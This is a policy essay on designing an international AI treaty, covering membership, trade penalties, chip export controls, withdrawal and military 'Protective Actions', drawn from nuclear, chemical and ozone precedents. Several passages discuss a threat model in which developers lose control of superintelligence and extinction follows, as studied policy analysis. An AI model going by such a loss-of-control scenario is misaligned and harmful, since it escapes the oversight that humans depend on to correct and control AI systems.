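- **Membership as something other than a state.** The convention on Pacific tuna, adopted in 2000, lets a "fishing entity" agree to be bound by its rules. Taiwan takes part in decisions as "Chinese Taipei", and China is a member too. A treaty on chips could have a similar annex for "producing economies".
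- **Counting without Taiwan.** American law could require chip designers to report everything they order from Taiwanese factories, and parties could check the chips on arrival. Inspectors would then have no way to tell whether a factory had made more than it reported.

The three-way agreement has the best record, but China had no vote on it in 1971 because it did not join the IAEA until 1984. China would have a decisive vote on an AI treaty, which would make little sense without it. The tuna convention is the more useful precedent because China has accepted it, though fish matter much less to China than the chip industry does. Drafters should settle Taiwan's position before they argue about thresholds, since the chip count depends on it.

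### When one outsider is enough

How much a country outside the treaty matters depends on how the harm builds up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the two extremes in 1983. Either everyone's efforts add up, or the result depends on whoever does least. For example, if each family on a low-lying island builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others have built.

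Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so if countries with 95 percent of emissions comply with a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, they get about 95 percent of the benefit. Between 2014 and 2017, factories in eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11, which the treaty bans, than the region had a few years earlier. Scientists traced the gas using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and emissions soon fell again. The violation probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery a little, but it did not cancel what other countries had achieved.

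Countries outside the treaty matter less for chemical weapons than the OPCW's case for universal membership implies. The OPCW argues that the world still lives under the threat of chemical weapons as long as any country might have them. But Syria's stock, about 1,300 tonnes, was roughly 2 percent of what the United States and Russia together declared. It was a terrible danger to Syrians but a much smaller one to everyone else, and the treaty's members gained a great deal by destroying their own weapons while Syria was still outside.

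When a single actor can cause the harm, the effect of leaving countries outside a treaty depends on how likely each of them is to cause it. Suppose 40 states could cause some catastrophe, and 38 of them (95 percent) join a treaty and comply while two stay out. In the table, each state has the same independent chance of causing the catastrophe over the next few decades if there is no treaty.

| Chance that any one unrestrained state causes it | Total risk without a treaty | Total risk with two states outside | Share of the risk removed |
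|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 1% | 33% | 2% | 94% |
| 10% | 99% | 19% | 81% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99% | 1% |

In the top rows, the treaty works almost as well as one on ozone, even though a single state could cause the whole disaster. In the bottom rows, it achieves almost nothing. Parties can therefore tolerate for some time an outsider whose laboratories might have a rare accident, but not one determined to do something that nearly always ends in catastrophe. In that case, the outcome for everyone depends on the least restrained state capable of doing it.

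Nuclear weapons belong somewhere in the middle, because a country can use them to destroy another's cities but has to expect retaliation. Experts have long disagreed about what this means for the spread of nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, argued that more nuclear states might mean fewer wars, because each would deter the others. Scott Sagan replied that every new arsenal adds risk, because armed forces have accidents and follow their own interests.

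Researchers disagree about how far the damage from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would reach. A team led from Rutgers University estimated in 2022 that soot from such a war could cool the planet enough to starve more than two billion people. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, had found in 2018 that much less soot would rise high enough to have this effect. If the Rutgers team is right, India and Pakistan, which are both outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), could cause a global famine by themselves.

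The NPT also shows that membership can overstate a treaty's coverage, since capacity inside a treaty is covered only if the treaty restrains it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had about 490 of the world's roughly 12,200 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025. The other 96 percent belonged to NPT members that the treaty allows to keep them.

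An engineered pandemic is close to the single-actor end, since a virus that spreads well needs only one release. It is less clear which row of the table applies. Most states are more likely to cause a pandemic by accident, which fits the upper rows, because a government has good reason not to release something that would also kill its own people. The lower rows would fit a state or cult that wanted mass death. It is also unclear how many people have the skill, since Esvelt's figure of tens of thousands is hard to reconcile with Aum Shinrikyo's failure.

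AI causes harms of both types. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence lists electronic waste, rising energy use and deepfakes, which mostly add up across countries. But it also describes an unreleased model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for high security. Developers gave only a small group of organisations access to such models. If a company in one country let anyone download an equally capable model, the other developers' restraint would lose most of its value.

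Scher and colleagues put superintelligence in the bottom row. They expect that any developer who built it with methods like today's would probably lose control of it, and that human extinction could plausibly follow, so they insist that a halt cover all countries. Many researchers think that outcome much less likely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, most respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, if AI surpasses humans at every task, below 10 percent, though 38 percent put it at 10 percent or higher. Others expect developers to keep control but fear what the winner would do with superintelligence. For them too, a single country outside the halt would be enough to cause the harm they fear.

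Nobody can settle which countries a treaty should include with present evidence, but drafters can set different membership rules for different provisions. Rules on deepfakes or energy use are worth having whichever countries sign, while a limit on the largest AI training runs is worth much less unless it covers every country that could exceed it.

### Countries with no say

Most countries could not exceed such a limit and have had little part in discussing one. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI checked which countries had endorsed or helped draft seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the OECD and G20 principles, a G7 statement, the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries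 took part in none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 African countries and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

The figure partly reflects membership rules, since only seven countries can belong to the G7. It also leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which nearly every government supported.

The count of 118 countries is also getting old, although UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* (2025) still quoted it a year later. By late February 2026, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Bangladesh and Guatemala, both counted in the 118, were two of the last to join. In July the UN invited all 193 members to Geneva for its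 first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A new count would therefore be lower, but the declaration is non-binding, and a two-day conference gives a small country little influence over the rules.

The Advisory Body objects partly on moral grounds, because it believes people should have a say in how the world governs a technology that affects them. It also expects, as a practical matter, that no state or group of states will be able to control AI alone as it spreads, and that gaps in the rules will invite a race to the bottom.

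Critics of two-tier treaties say they lock in the leaders' advantage. Under the NPT, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would keep their existing large models, and a country without one could not train its own. But Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement, so the leaders would give something up as well.

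Defenders of small groups reply that some countries have to go first. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* says it makes sense for G7 members to start, because AI has advanced most in those countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that smaller coalitions can avoid gridlock and help wider efforts, and that the UN's process cannot bind the United States or China.

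The need for speed is a good reason to use a small group of drafters, but not to choose the G7, which does not include China. Malaysia has many data centres but took part in none of the seven initiatives. Choosing the drafters by capacity would include China and Malaysia, along with India and the United Arab Emirates.

Another reason not to have all 193 governments draft the treaty together is that the result might do more to spread AI than to limit it. The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues note that governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Most governments could reasonably want a treaty that spreads AI, since they have seen few of its benefits.

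Most of Africa would still be outside a drafting group chosen by capacity. Leaving out a country such as Zambia would have little effect on the risk in the first few years. But the treaty would later depend on Zambia to inspect its own data centres and refuse foreign companies looking for a place to operate. Its government could fairly ask why it should enforce a limit that others can change without its vote.

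## Drawing countries in and answering violations

Treaty members can offer a country like Zambia something in return for enforcing the treaty's limits. If offers are not enough, members can restrict trade with countries that stay out, refuse to sell them the equipment they need, penalise violators and, as a last resort, attack. Governments have tried all of these, mostly to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

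### Benefits for members

The NPT offered help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to this technology and requires other parties to help if they can. One of the best results was in the United Arab Emirates, which secured American cooperation in 2009 by promising not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It now has four South Korean power reactors.

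The same kind of help can bring a country closer to building a bomb. The United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iran in 1957 and supplied its first research reactor, and China helped it open a second research centre in 1984, according to CNN's *Iran's Nuclear Capabilities Fast Facts* (2026). India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to get the bomb, partly because outsiders watched them closely and they had more to lose from sanctions. On either view, it is safer to supply reactors and fuel than the means to make fuel.

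An AI treaty could follow the same rule by offering access to computing power instead of chips. A government that rents time in a monitored data centre abroad can use medical and scientific models without having hardware it could misuse, and the supplier can cut off its access at once. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, countries could also keep running their own chips as long as inspectors could supervise them, which gives countries that have chips a reason to join. In a similar bargain between companies, G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

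Offers of AI access to treaty members have to be better than what outsiders can get for free, and anyone can already download a model like Kimi K3. Governments that came to rely on rented AI for hospitals or tax collection would also worry that the supplier might cut them off over an unrelated dispute. A treaty could reduce that worry by letting suppliers cut off access only after the treaty body had found a violation.

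Some governments care more about security than technology. American protection helped persuade South Korea to do without nuclear weapons, but weaker promises have a bad record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have often cited Libya as a warning.

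A country that gave up advanced AI would have a similar worry, because the leading powers would keep the models they already had. Members could promise each other early access to models that find flaws in software, so that each could repair its own systems first. This modest guarantee might be the most believable one, because a government could easily tell whether the others were keeping it.

### Limits on trade with outsiders

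The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to penalise countries that stayed out. Its parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. They later also banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties, and imports from non-parties of products containing them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Non-parties that could show they were meeting the same limits were exempt.

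South Korea, which exported products covered by the trade rules, is the usual example of a country that those rules brought into the Montreal Protocol. It joined in 1992. China and India are less clear cases because both joined only after the parties had agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries replace ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund was to have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. By 2009 every member of the United Nations belonged to the protocol. The trade ban and the fund arrived at almost the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each did to bring countries in, but the ban probably made it much riskier to wait.

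The CWC's trade limits gave its members less leverage over countries outside it. In April 2000 the ban on trade with non-parties, which already covered Schedule 1 chemicals, was extended to Schedule 2. The prospect of losing trade mattered in Washington, where the American chemical industry warned in 1997 that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected the convention. But most countries that joined had little chemical industry to protect, and Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out for more than a quarter of a century despite the restrictions. They can still buy the bulk chemicals in Schedule 3.

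Barrett's coalition model can show why a trade penalty may work only after many countries have joined. Take 40 identical countries, and suppose again that joining takes 10 from a country's payoff and adds 4 to every country's payoff, including its own. Now add a rule that members do not trade with outsiders, and suppose that each broken trading relationship takes 1 from each side's payoff. The table shows one country's payoff from joining and from staying out when 10 or 30 others have already joined.

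| | No penalty, 10 others in | No penalty, 30 others in | Penalty, 10 others in | Penalty, 30 others in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 34 | 114 | 5 | 105 |
| Stay out | 40 | 120 | 30 | 90 |

Without the penalty, the country is always better off by 6 if it stays out. With the penalty, it joins if 30 others have joined, because it would lose trade with 30 countries by staying out but with only nine by joining. If only 10 others have joined, it stays out, because joining would cut it off from 29 countries.

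If *k* of the other 39 countries have joined, joining pays when

*k* − (39 − *k*) > 6,

which means when *k* is at least 23. Below that number the penalty does harm, because members lose more trade than outsiders do and have a reason to leave. Above it, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest, until all 40 have joined. A treaty should therefore delay its trade penalty until enough countries have ratified. Real countries are not identical, of course, and a treaty that included both the United States and China would probably reach that point with far fewer members. A country that hardly trades, such as North Korea, would feel little pressure at any point.

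Trade restrictions in an AI treaty would have to concentrate on chips and computing services. Customs officers can recognise a chip, and regulators can forbid companies to rent computing power to customers in countries outside the treaty, but neither can tell whether a forbidden model designed a drug or wrote a piece of software. The Montreal Protocol's parties faced the same problem with goods made using the banned chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They considered restricting those goods and decided it was not feasible.

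### Refusing to supply

Members can go further and deny outsiders what they need for the restricted work. After India's nuclear test in 1974, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, decides by consensus and issues guidelines that are not legally binding. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear facilities, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers.

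The rules slowed programmes but did not stop the most determined ones. Pakistan built its enrichment plant using parts bought from European companies and designs that the engineer A.Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Khan's network then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

By 2008 the 1992 condition was hurting India, which had too little uranium of its own and was running its power reactors at about half capacity. That September the suppliers exempted it at the urging of the United States, which wanted a partner in Asia. In return India promised to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests, accept an Additional Protocol and open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection. It kept the other eight reactors and its weapons outside the inspection system.

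Supporters of the exemption, including Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director-general, argued that it brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection than decades of isolation had. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, and the United States refused. China then agreed to build two more reactors for Pakistan, and said that a contract it had signed before joining the suppliers' group covered them.

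Other holdouts could reasonably conclude that a country can outlast a supply ban if it is large and useful enough to a great power. Pakistan's case also suggested that smaller countries need a friendly supplier to do the same. The suppliers could have limited the damage by publishing conditions that any holdout could meet, instead of making an exception for one country. Drafters of an AI treaty will face similar requests and should write the conditions for partial access before anyone asks.

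### What chip controls have achieved

The United States has tried supply denial in AI since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands restricted equipment sales in 2023. The controls have probably kept China's share of world computing power well below what its companies could have paid for, but Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad.

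Prosecutions cover only a small part of the smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. Exporters also have less reason to obey rules that they expect Washington to change. On the same day that the Justice Department described the network, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue.

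Chinese substitutes are improving, but Huawei still produces only a few percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The Chinese government has discouraged its companies from buying some of the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington allows, which gives Huawei a protected market. Export controls seem to have made China more determined to make its own chips while delaying its ability to do so.

The controls are poorly suited to bringing China into a treaty because the United States has never told China what it could do to have them lifted. A treaty could instead lift them for any country that joined and accepted inspection. If China joined, it could also withhold Huawei's chips from countries that stayed out, leaving them without a large alternative supplier. Scher and colleagues would start with such controls against countries outside the treaty. They would also ban research into making better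 AI chips, partly so that no outsider could learn to build its own supply.

### Leaving to escape a penalty

A country that is already inside can answer pressure by withdrawing. Under the NPT, each party judges for itself whether "extraordinary events" justify leaving.

In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the NPT, but it suspended the notice a day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003, it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, since it had already served all but one day of the notice ten years earlier.

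The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was legal. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles and a nuclear bomb. Those sanctions have since weakened. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

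The Security Council tried to close part of this gap in 2009 by affirming that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT, and by encouraging suppliers to require the return of equipment if a buyer leaves. Scher and colleagues would go much further. A country leaving their proposed agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, ship its monitored chips and chip-making machines abroad or make them permanently unusable. It would remain open to attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. They acknowledge that these terms go beyond the withdrawal clauses they could find in past treaties.

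A government leaving in bad faith would keep its chips, so Scher and colleagues also list physical safeguards that they left out of the draft. Members could place large data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Or new chips could need regular licences from several governments to keep working. Against a smaller country, these safeguards would be much more useful than a promise to hand over hardware. They would also make every member's economy depend on the goodwill of whoever issued the licences, and some governments would refuse to join on those terms.

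### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and violated it while remaining a member. Still, an international operation removed and destroyed the chemicals Syria had declared. Without that operation, Assad's government would have had far more sarin to use in the years of war that followed.

But inspectors soon found gaps in the declaration and later concluded that Syrian forces had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. The convention's parties had few penalties of their own and did not use one until April 2021. That month they voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Newsday reports that no member had received such a penalty before. The suspension embarrassed Assad's government but did it little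 other harm, and the declaration stayed incomplete.

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria then added a production plant and two storage sites to its declaration, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. In August the OPCW confirmed the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs.

The suspension was supposed to last until Syria had completed a list of measures set in 2020 (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). In July 2026 the executive council restored Syria's rights anyway, citing a "change in circumstances" (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). Nineteen of the 26 problems that inspectors had raised since 2014 were still open. Restoring Syria's rights was sensible, because a new government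 that admits to its predecessor's violations should be better off than one that hides them. An AI treaty could include a similar reward, such as a period in which any member could declare hidden chips without penalty.

### Iran

Iran's case has involved almost every tool short of expulsion. Its secret enrichment plant was exposed in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent and accepted more inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60 percent by 2021.

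On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board formally found Iran in violation of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors unable to tell what Iran had. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and Britain, France and Germany responded by restoring UN sanctions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025).

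When the war began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since the war began. They had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

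WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reported that inspectors returned to undamaged sites after the first war, and that the IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

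The legal process went on during the war. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to three, with Russia, China and Niger against. Russia and China can veto any new penalties. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

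In November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked that its dealings with inspectors stay confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Like Iraq in the 1990s, Iran has reason to fear that inspectors' findings will help its enemies choose targets, though a government with something to hide could also use that fear as an excuse.

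Some Iranian politicians want Iran to leave the NPT. A bill submitted in March 2026 would withdraw the country from the treaty and repeal the law that implemented the 2015 deal. Its supporters say that membership did not protect Iran from attack (Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*). Withdrawal would need approval from parliament and the Guardian Council, which reviews Iranian laws (The Indian Express' *Iranian politicians push for nuclear treaty exit* (2026)). Lawmakers submitted another bill after the September referral. In mid-November Iran was still a party, but a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

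The world knew far more about Iran's uranium on 12 June 2025, before the strikes, than it did seventeen months later. Inspectors could measure the stock before the attacks, and Iran could now be hiding it. Other governments may also have noticed that Iran was bombed while inside the NPT, and that North Korea, which left and built weapons, was not. Defenders of the strikes can say that Iran probably cannot enrich much uranium now, and that it had spent years stalling inspectors. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November that economic pressure had made further military action unnecessary, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

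### Protective Actions

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes as a precedent for Article XII, the most severe clause in their draft. It lets any party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that another party, a country outside the treaty or a private group is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres.

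The clause requires governments to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before attacking, except in emergencies. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and may not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the treaty's council reviews each action, though only after it has begun.

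Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for writing the threat of force into the treaty. They believe superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so stopping it is self-defence. They also expect some leaders to see superintelligence as a prize, and such leaders might ignore anything short of a believable threat of force. Most treaties leave such threats unstated, but Scher and colleagues think a clear rule deters better and leaves less room for abuse.

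Escalation is a danger. Only parties to the treaty promise not to retaliate, and the most likely target is a country that never joined. A narrow strike can also grow into a wider conflict. The American and Israeli campaign against Iran began with nuclear sites and military commanders in June 2025. By September 2026 the United States was sinking Iranian oil tankers and Iran was hitting American targets in Jordan, according to Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council*. Scher and colleagues answer that force is a last resort and must end once the danger has passed. Keeping to that limit depends on the attacker's restraint and the target's willingness to stop fighting.

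Preventive strikes have not always led to wider wars. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and neither country retaliated directly. Syria did not rebuild, but Iraq started a larger and better hidden programme, which historians such as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer trace partly to the 1981 attack.

An attacker may also hit the wrong target. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Khartoum because a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas. The evidence looked much weaker afterwards. Data centres would be harder to judge than factories. In the earlier example of false alarms, about one in six flagged states was innocent even after a second independent check.

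Under the draft, an accused party must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours, explain itself within five days, and admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision to send them. Scher and colleagues hope that this is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act. But a large site could finish a forbidden run sooner than that, so a government that feared such a run might attack before it got an answer. The problem would be smaller if the treaty allowed force only against preparations for a much larger run, which would take weeks or months and leave more evidence.

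A strike could also destroy that evidence. According to Defence24, Israel's attacks on Syrian military sites may have ruined documents and equipment that chemical inspectors needed. After an attack on a data centre, investigators might never learn what the chips had been computing or whether the results, such as a trained model, had survived because someone had copied them elsewhere.

The legal case for the clause is weak, at least against countries that have not joined the treaty. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act just before an attack, but few would extend this to a training run that might produce something dangerous later. Countries cannot remove a non-party's rights by signing a treaty among themselves, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council could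 authorise force, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoed it.

Scher and colleagues reply that countries will protect themselves whatever any law or treaty says. That is a fair prediction, but it weakens the case for the clause, because governments willing to break the law do not need the treaty's permission. Their better argument is that rules agreed in advance might restrain an attacker a little. A treaty could keep most of that benefit by listing the limits on force without granting any new right to use it. Such a treaty would probably also attract more members, because few governments would sign a text that authorised others to bomb them.

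### Who would stop the United States or China

All of these measures work better against weak countries than strong ones. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by sharing everything the inspectorate learns with both countries and letting each do its own monitoring. Article XII does not exempt either country from attack, but a strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war.

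If one of two rival countries cheats on a treaty, the most believable response is for the other to resume its own work. The INF Treaty ended this way in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile and failing for years to get it to comply. The threat of ending a treaty can deter cheating only if the cheater would gain little advantage before the other side caught up.

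Suppose one country takes three months to discover the other's secret training and two more to restart its own. The cheat gets a five-month head start, slightly less than China's present lag behind the best American models. But if AI had begun to improve itself quickly, five months might decide the race. Faster detection would shorten the head start. Keeping chips ready for use would too, but it would also help the cheat. Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled both the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to start again. They decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI.

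They also mention a mutual kill switch, which would let American and Chinese officials permanently disable each other's large clusters. It would be much less dangerous than a missile. But each government would have to trust the other not to use it during a crisis over Taiwan and to keep hackers away from it, which seems too much to ask of either at present.

Economic pressure is more realistic, because the United States and China can each hurt the other. The United States and its allies control most of the equipment for making advanced chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. When China tightened its export controls on rare earths in October 2025, the United States agreed within weeks to suspend a new export rule aimed at Chinese companies, and China suspended most of the new controls. Other countries have less influence.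 Taiwan, for instance, could hardly refuse to sell chips to the United States, which protects it.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or an unusual jump in the use of chips. When a sign appeared, both would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman, a former chair of the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, does not expect perfect verification and wants only to make cheating visible and harmful enough to the cheater that each side is better off complying. The agreement could also state which chip and mineral exports each side would stop if the other refused to pause. Neither government would then have to devise a response during a crisis, or choose between doing nothing and going to war.
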